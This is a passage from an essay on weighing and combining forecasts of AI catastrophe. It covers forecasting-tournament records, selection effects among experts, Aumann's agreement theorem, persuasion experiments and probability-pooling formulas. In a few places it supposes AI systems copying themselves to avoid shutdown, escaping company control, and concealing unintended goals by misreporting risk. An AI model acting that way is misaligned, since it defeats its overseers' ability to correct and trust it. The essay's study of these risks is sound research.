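|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so they were not independent. Treating them as a single test reduces the factor to a little under 3. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably nearer to 3.

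The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts sometimes by more. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who expected every technology to advance quickly would therefore have seemed well informed about AI but not about carbon capture.

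Accounts differ on who did better in an earlier forecasting contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began collecting forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both report that progress exceeded nearly everyone's predictions.

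More recent comparisons favour people who follow AI closely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

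An open contest run by the AI Digest drew 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and already worried. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

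| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
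| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group predicted test scores well but was worse at predicting effects on the world. It underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which the company did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could really help non-experts create such a threat. So people who worried about AI in general could still underestimate a specific danger from it.

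The superforecasters have also been changing their minds, so anyone who discounts them because of their 2022 forecasts should also consider their recent ones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters were asked for a second time, nine months after the first, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The panel also forecast when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups predicted that AI would be able to do tasks of about three and a half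 hours by the end of 2026. When the survey closed in May, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

### From test scores to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the people who predicted AI progress best did not agree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for timelines rather than risk. People who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored slightly lower on the research-related tests than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

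Even a clear difference in accuracy would settle only part of the dispute. The researcher's 20% combined a 50% chance of AI that outperforms people at every task with a 40% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and her colleague's 0.1% combined 5% with 2%. If he accepts her 50% because he has underestimated progress for years, his estimate rises tenfold to 1%, which is still a twentieth of hers. They would still disagree about whether people could keep such AI under control, and a record of predicting mathematics scores is little evidence of who is right about that.

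Waiting won't produce a useful track record on catastrophe itself. If the researcher spreads her 20% evenly over the years to 2100, she gives about a 97% chance that the next ten years pass without catastrophe. Her colleague puts this above 99.9%. Ten quiet years would favour him by a factor of only 1.03, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. Estimates over short periods are easier to test. Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for a single year, and if that year passed normally, the result would favour an estimate near zero over his by a factor of 1.25.

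Smaller events provide more evidence about whose judgment to trust. If AI systems begin causing accidents that kill hundreds of people, or repeatedly escape the control of the companies running them, someone who predicted this deserves more trust when estimating the risk of larger losses of control. The inference is still uncertain, because a society that suffers small disasters may learn how to prevent large ones.

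### Who joins which group

People don't become AI safety researchers at random. Suppose 1,000 students read the same introduction to AI risk and give a median estimate of 5% for the probability of catastrophe, and their estimates differ only because of temperament. If the 100 most worried, whose median is 30%, go into AI safety, a survey of the field will find a median of 30% even if none of them has learned anything since. It would be a mistake to attribute that higher estimate to expert study.

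AI companies may instead attract people who are more optimistic than average, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it. Their employees also have money and careers at stake. Consistent with this, industry respondents in Field's 2025 survey were far more likely than safety researchers to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. But people also join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer, and several high estimates come from company staff. Researchers can learn more from people whose views moved against their starting point. Holden Karnofsky, for example, publicly dismissed the risk before coming to take it seriously, a change that is harder to attribute to the temperament he brought to the subject.

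Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, argues that selection has made the experts too pessimistic. His subject is engineered pandemics, but some of his evidence concerns AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI shouldn't affect the risk of natural events, so Clancy infers that some people are pessimistic or optimistic about everything. He thinks the pessimists are more likely to be wrong. Their pessimism gives them a reason to study catastrophes and become experts, whereas he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would take up forecasting and do well at it.

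One plausible reason, though, is that contests correct people who are too optimistic about elections or wars far more reliably than people who are too optimistic about rare disasters. Suppose a contest asks about ten unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. There is an 82% chance that none happens, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every time beats one who correctly said 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a formula that predicted no change did better than individual participants in the 2022 tournament, partly because many of the unlikely events did not occur.

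The correlation also doesn't show which group is wrong about asteroids and volcanoes. Suppose a supervolcano erupts once every 20,000 years on average, and a quarter of such eruptions would kill a tenth of humanity. The chance by 2100 would then be about 0.1%, close to the worried group's answer. People who think food supplies and governments are fragile also have a consistent reason to give higher probabilities to both kinds of disaster. Even if Clancy is right, dividing the researcher's odds by 14, the ratio between the two groups' answers, only lowers her estimate from 20% to about 1.8%, which is still far above her colleague's 0.1%.

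Another of Clancy's reasons for preferring superforecasters is that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes. Among experts, the best fifth of predictors gave an estimate of 1.1% and the worst fifth gave 32%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But most participants gave low estimates, so anyone who gave a low estimate and assumed that others agreed would also have predicted well.

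Clancy's other reason is an older forecast of biological attacks. The midpoints of the experts' estimates implied 2.75 attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one occurred. Even if 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing one attack or none. Clancy calls such evidence scant, and puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four.

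### Judging one person

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed many of the first arguments that AI could destroy humanity, and has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists his probability of doom as above 95%. In 2022 a dispute began over how far to trust him, and it raised most of the problems with judging an individual's reliability.

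His critics say that at each stage of his career he has made a dramatic, confident prediction about technology, and that the older ones were wrong. As a young man he believed nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. In the 2000s he was confident that AI would advance very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, when the arguments for this still had large gaps. Although he was young when he made the nanotechnology prediction, it resembles his present one closely enough to count against his present one.

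Yudkowsky's defenders answer that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that researchers with cleaner records have often just said less. Checking only public predictions also favors people who repeat the consensus, because their errors are small and everyone shares them. Newcomers who defer to these people will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Many researchers later came to share Yudkowsky's concern about AI, and his defenders count this as better evidence of his judgment than a list of mistakes.

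The critic who drew up the list of mistakes in 2022 said that it was cherry-picked, and later explained that these were the examples that had come to mind first. This weakens the list, because three failures would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment if he had made five bold predictions than if he had made 50. The critic also conceded that the piece had not properly supported its main conclusion, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

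Even so, the critics are right to separate originality from accuracy. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best person to say how likely it is. Someone can also propose an idea early because they need less evidence than others to become confident. Yudkowsky's influence is also little evidence of good judgement, since his essays would be just as good or bad a guide to his judgement if nobody had read them. His defenders say that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and he has a strong claim to attention for that purpose. But someone choosing between estimates of 5% and 95% needs a well-calibrated judge, and his record gives little reason to think he is unusually well calibrated. The researcher could let him change which dangers she studies and still give his 95% no more weight than another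 capable researcher's estimate.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think nobody's estimate of the probability of catastrophe deserves deference. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Weather forecasts rest on physics and a long history of similar days, but there is no history of AI extinctions to consult. Shendruk adds that an average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

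Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting rigorous by having people state exactly what they expect, set a deadline and wait. This method works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Harford also doubts that an accurate probability would help much. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what sort of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast, the company could have failed to anticipate laptops.

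The sceptics are right that these estimates are falsely precise, since nobody can tell a 10% risk from a 12% risk on present evidence. But if expert estimates carry no information, hearing one should leave a researcher's own estimate unchanged, not lower it to near zero. Low estimates such as 0.1% can't be based on past AI extinctions either, because there have been none. Governments and companies also have to decide how much to spend on safety and whether to release particular systems, and those decisions imply some view of the risk even if nobody writes it down. Ezra Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy disagreements are harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities.

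People can also check parts of the estimates. A forecaster might reach 10% from claims about how soon AI will do most research, how often models disobey instructions during tests, and how quickly companies fix the problem. Experiments can provide evidence about each of these. Harford's complaint about the computer maker is a good reason to ask for those claims along with the number, and to defer less to anyone who can't supply them.

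### AI systems as judges

AI systems are also becoming candidates for deference. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. In spring 2026 the professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, which covered politics, business, health and technology, including whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March (*FutureEval Spring Results*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in mid-2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Two equally good teams could easily differ by as little as they did that summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

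Other contests also suggest that AI models now forecast about as well as the best humans. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) found that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that bots couldn't compete with the best humans. Older claims of parity relied on questions whose answers were already known and, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, might have leaked to the models. Live contests avoid this problem because the answers aren't known when the forecasts are made.

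The Forecasting Research Institute now has several leading AI models forecast AI disasters. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its human experts gave 0.3% and 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by the same dates. Forecasting Research explains that the human experts were asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, so an AI takeover that killed fewer people than that would not count.

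Since the models score this close to the professionals, their estimates deserve roughly the same weight as a good superforecaster's. Like superforecasters, though, they have been tested on different questions from the one the researcher cares about. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats it as an open problem how much their skill declines on less conventional questions, including conditional ones such as what would happen to the stock market if a given party won an election. Estimates of catastrophe often depend on such conditions, for example whether governments slow AI development. The models' estimates of AI risk also probably reflect published human ones, so a researcher who has already moved towards those human estimates should move less when a model agrees with them.

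A clever adviser must also be honest to deserve trust, and the researcher fears, among other things, that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend and conceal it. Such a system might well report a low risk of catastrophe. Accurate forecasts of elections and share prices would not rule out this kind of deception, because the system could forecast those honestly and mislead people only about itself.

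## Do opposed forecasters converge when they share their reasons?

Besides deciding whom to trust, the researcher could discuss the reasons on both sides with people who disagree with her. A 1976 theorem implies that ideal reasoners who did this would come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opposing forecasters together to discuss AI risk, and both times their forecasts hardly changed.

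### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in an event are common knowledge between them, those credences are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. The theorem also assumes that both people revise their credences by Bayes' rule, and that this is common knowledge too.

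In Aumann's example, two people start out thinking every degree of bias in a coin is equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the one who sees tails gives 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reaching agreement takes longer if they don't know how much the other has seen. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the number alone whether it rests on one toss or four. Each would still revise somewhat and announce a new number, from which the other would learn a little more. They would continue until their numbers matched.

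Another of his examples, put here in terms of cards, shows that merely knowing each other's credences is not enough for two people to agree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Maya and Tom each estimate the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Maya learns whether it is from the lower or upper pair, and Tom learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Maya says 1/2, as she would have for the upper pair, and Tom says 1/3. They disagree even though each could have predicted the other's answer.

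But the disagreement ends if they keep talking. Once Tom has said 1/3, everyone knows that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Maya would now know that and drop to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Tom rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. If both credences are common knowledge, both people know that the truth lies in a set of possibilities throughout which Maya's credence is constant and so is Tom's. Maya's average credence over that set equals the prior probability of the event given the set, and so does Tom's. They have the same prior, so they have the same credence.

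The theorem does not require the researcher and her colleague to be equally expert or to explain their reasons. So if they keep openly stating 20% and 0.1%, either they have different priors or at least one of them doubts that the other is reasoning well or speaking honestly. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities. He thought this might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, because people can respect someone's intelligence and still suspect them of a systematic bias.

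### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave specialists and superforecasters an incentive to persuade each other. They forecast in four stages, working in teams to refine their estimates and written reasons. As Hadshar explains, the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, so they rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

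The table shows the median estimates. The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, which fewer people answered. The row above them shows what those same people estimated during the tournament. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
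|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same outcome, survey respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Among those who answered the survey, the experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. It was six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, and little more than twice as high when they also looked ahead to 2200. The comparison is rough, since only about 20 experts answered and the survey didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Still, it suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about timing.

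Discussion did much less to close the gap. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other. Few people changed their minds even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The tournament was not a very good test of whether argument can bring forecasters closer together. Participants who commented on the announcement complained that they often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that comment threads were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The organisers also paid people for persuading others but not for being persuaded. Reciprocal scoring rewards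 people for knowing what the other side thinks, which they can do without agreeing.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they faced no risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely thinks that AI is safe now and will be dangerous in 30 years would make similar forecasts. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, which is better evidence of bias.

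### Eight weeks of talking to opponents

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much closer contact. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

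They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless would not count. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

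This closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points but only about 8% of it in log odds, and the concerned group's odds were still more than 200 times the sceptics'. Even this convergence may overstate the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

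Such a small sample can't show how often people in general would converge. In a group of 11, the median is one person's answer. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

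One reason is that the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies and whether AI systems tried to seize power. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said demonstrations would.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. The groups also gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

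Besides extinction, these last estimates included AI halving the human population or making people's lives very unhappy, so some of the agreement may come from the broader question rather than the longer period. The period seems to matter too, since the superforecasters in the tournament survey tripled their estimate of extinction when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. A sceptic who gives 0.12% by 2100 may still take AI seriously. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

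### What kept them apart

Evidence suggests that disagreements about AI risk come more from beliefs about causes and the future than from values. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. Claims about what causes what made up 40.1% of the underlying conflicts, compared with the 28.6% expected if guests had disagreed equally often about every kind of premise. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Disagreements about values and about present facts were both less common than expected.

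For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and that many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody could recover from the first catastrophic failure. Most of the guests never debated each other, and a conversation might have resolved some conflicts or exposed new ones. However, the participants in the 2023 project did talk to each other, and they too differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of how AI would behave.

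Such people could still disagree after reasoning perfectly if they started with different priors. Suppose a test finds an AI model copying itself to avoid shutdown, and both colleagues think this is ten times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it is not. The researcher goes from 20% to about 71%, and her colleague goes from 0.1% to about 1%. Both have updated on the same evidence in the same way, but her odds are still about 250 times his. The participants in 2023 did seem to have different priors. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tend to think the world is more resilient to catastrophe.

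There is also evidence that people distrusted the other side's judgement. The sceptics doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps were useful for forecasting, so they had a reason to discount people who relied on them. But participants were willing to defer to some people. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted person's change of mind would suggest that there was surprising new information, though social pressure might also explain it.

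Some evidence is hard to put into words. A researcher who has worked with AI models for ten years may have a sense of how they fail that she can't convey in a document, and an experienced forecaster may have a similar sense of how often alarming stories come true. This helps explain why arguments fail to persuade, but not why the listener ignores the speaker's estimate, which can reflect information the speaker can't express, as it did with the coin.

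Social pressure is a less well supported explanation. One tournament participant thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn, and a researcher whose friends and employer all worry about AI might suffer socially or professionally for no longer worrying. But neither project measured either effect. I think the best explanation is that forecasters started from different assumptions and tended to trust people who shared them.

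A conciliationist would say that most participants should have moved further. After eight weeks, they could no longer assume that their opponents had simply missed the arguments. Neither group could appeal to a better general record either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's near-term questions. A participant could still deny that the others were peers on this question, but would need a reason that did not depend on the disputed arguments.

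A steadfast thinker would see nothing wrong with the lack of convergence in itself. If one group had read the evidence correctly, it was right to keep its view, and the other group should have adopted it. Someone with Kelly's later view would add that the opposing opinions also deserve some weight, especially when the evidence is this hard to read. The experiment doesn't show which group read it correctly, and both groups held equally firmly to their views.

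### Where an unusual belief came from

The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a way to choose between groups without simply trusting one's own side. Under his proposal, you should shift your view towards a group's if you know that its unusual belief comes more from learning, and less from unusual starting assumptions, than outsiders would suppose. If you know that its members held the belief from the start, you should shift towards everyone else's view instead.

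Suppose half of a population initially gives a claim a probability of 33% and the other half gives it 50%. A woman then does some research, which everyone expects to have an 80% chance of being uninformative, a 10% chance of justifying a 17-point increase in her credence, and a 10% chance of justifying a 17-point decrease. Afterwards she says 50%. An outsider can't tell whether she began at 33% and learned something or began at 50% and learned nothing. The second is eight times as probable, so he should raise his own credence by only about two points. If he knew that she began at 33%, he should raise it by the full 17 points, and if he knew that she began at 50%, he shouldn't change it.

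This is more demanding than dismissing sceptics because they haven't studied the arguments. Trammell's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who is less worried about AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky and has spent far less time on it. Under the theorem's conditions, Zuckerberg wouldn't need to study the arguments, because he could learn from Yudkowsky's opinion. If he hears that opinion and remains unconvinced, that is some evidence against it. Religious scholars usually know the arguments for their religion better than anyone else, but few outsiders think this is enough to show that the religion is true.

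Trammell applies the rule to effective altruists, who tend to give high probabilities both to AI catastrophe and to explosive economic growth from AI. He thinks many of them began with ordinary views about growth and changed their minds after a lot of research, so he gives their views on growth significantly more weight than other people's. He gives their views on catastrophe only slightly more weight, because many early members were worried before there was much research, and people who found the worry plausible were more likely to stay. Still, he thinks learning played a somewhat larger part in those views than sceptics outside the movement would expect.

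Someone might object that a group can deserve credit for its starting assumptions. If people who took strange technological possibilities seriously have been right more often than others over the past decade, perhaps their instincts are good. Trammell replies that outsiders can see that record too, so giving it more weight than they do requires knowing something about it that they don't. He raises a similar problem for his own example, explosive growth. Investors could make a lot of money by predicting it correctly, so if the evidence is good and public, it is puzzling that so few have acted on it.

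The rule is hardest to apply when the researcher most needs it. The people who know how a group formed its beliefs are usually its members, and they have an interest in remembering that the evidence persuaded them. Someone who was frightened by a film at 15 and read the technical papers at 25 may honestly cite the papers as the reason for their belief. A group's average can also rise simply because sceptics leave. Old, dated estimates would help, particularly if some came from people who later lost interest. If the researcher found that she had written down 2% before reading any of the papers, and that her colleague had said 0.1% both before and after reading them, both would have some reason to move towards her current 20%. They would not have that reason if she had already written down 20% before reading.

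## How can many probabilities be turned into one?

Once the researcher has decided how far to trust her colleague, she needs a formula for combining his 0.1% with her 20%. Even if she gives both estimates equal weight, the result depends on the formula, since averaging the probabilities gives about 10% and averaging the log odds gives about 1.6%. If she treats his estimate as evidence instead, she can end up with almost any probability, including one below 0.1% or above 20%.

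### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. Suppose n people give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ are never negative and sum to 1. Then:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. For each possible outcome, you raise every person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiply the results. These products usually sum to less than 1, so you then divide each of them by their total. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging the log odds, L₁ to Lₙ:

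pooled log odds = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

If the researcher trusts herself three times as much as her colleague, her weight is 3/4 and his is 1/4. The linear pool then gives 15% and the logarithmic pool gives about 6%.

The two pools differ most when an expert gives a probability close to 0 or 1. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden think 3% is sensible if the experts are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to say 0.1%, while the one who says 50% may have no evidence at all. But experts on AI catastrophe have no record that could show they are calibrated at 0.1%. An overconfident expert can greatly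 lower the logarithmic pool, and one who says exactly 0 makes it 0 whatever the others say.

The linear pool comes with a guarantee about squared error. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the equally weighted average of the probabilities. The proof takes two lines:

x − pᵢ = (x − m) + (m − pᵢ), where the terms (m − pᵢ) average to zero.

So the average of (x − pᵢ)² equals (x − m)² plus the average of (pᵢ − m)².

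The last term can't be negative, so the pool's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The difference between the two is the variance of the members' estimates. Oliver averaged Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4, so his squared error was 0.04 below their average squared error, whether or not the tree was an oak.

The guarantee compares the pool with picking one of the two estimates at random, so the pool can still do worse than its best member. If no catastrophe happens, the researcher's squared error is 0.04, her colleague's is 0.000001 and the pool's is about 0.01. The pool does better than the average of 0.02, but she would have done far better to adopt her colleague's figure. If a catastrophe does happen, her own 20% does better than the pool. The guarantee therefore matters most to someone who can't tell which of the two is the better judge.

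It also doesn't show that the linear pool is the best formula, because that depends on how you measure error. If an event happens, people who gave it 1% and 0.1% have almost the same squared error, 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that the linear pool guarantees the largest improvement over a randomly chosen expert under squared error, and that the logarithmic pool does so under the logarithmic score. Someone who thinks the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk is important therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. However, the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't establish which pool does better on real questions.

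Anyone who averages probabilities needs to keep track of the original figures, because averaging them one at a time makes the result depend on the order. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe someone at 30% who meets one peer at 50% and another at 80%. If she averages her current figure with each peer's in turn, she ends at 60% if she meets the 80% peer last and 52.5% if she meets that peer first. Averaging all three original figures at once gives 53.3%.

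### What each average preserves

Another way to choose a formula is to decide which properties it should have and then work out which formulas have them. Dietrich and List (2014) review the results in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. One natural requirement is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities its members give that event. A committee could then settle its probability of AI catastrophe without asking what anyone thinks about unemployment. Another is that if all the members hold the same opinions, the group should hold them too. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) showed that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both requirements.

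The reason is that probabilities have to add up. Suppose the possible outcomes are extinction, a loss of control that leaves survivors, and no catastrophe. The group's probability of catastrophe must equal the sum of its probabilities for the first two. But the group has to calculate each of these probabilities using only the members' probabilities for that event. Only weighted sums give results that add up whatever the members think, and the unanimity requirement makes the weights sum to 1.

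The weights must also be the same for every event. A group can't give more weight to biologists on engineered pandemics and to machine learning researchers on AI, because its probabilities might then fail to add up. This is a serious drawback when the members are specialists. In the rule's favour, Dietrich and List point out that working event by event is simple, and that nobody can change the group's answer to one question by adding or removing other questions.

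Another requirement is that a formula be externally Bayesian. Suppose two experts give catastrophe probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then both learn something that is four times as probable if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it is not. The formula must give the same result whether the experts update first and then pool, or pool first and then update the pooled probability.

| Formula, equal weights | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
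|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 55% | 63% |
| Logarithmic pool | 57% | 57% |

If the experts update first, they move to 31% and 80%, which average 55%. If they average first, they get 30%, which the evidence raises to 63%. Dietrich and List point out that someone who controls when a group learns a fact could exploit this gap to change the group's conclusion. The logarithmic pool avoids the problem because the evidence adds the same amount, the logarithm of 4, to everyone's log odds and therefore to their average.

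Genest proved in 1984 that logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes every externally Bayesian formula and gives conditions under which the logarithmic pool is the only one left. Dietrich and List consider these extra conditions technical and not very compelling in themselves, so the theorems support using the logarithmic pool but don't require it.

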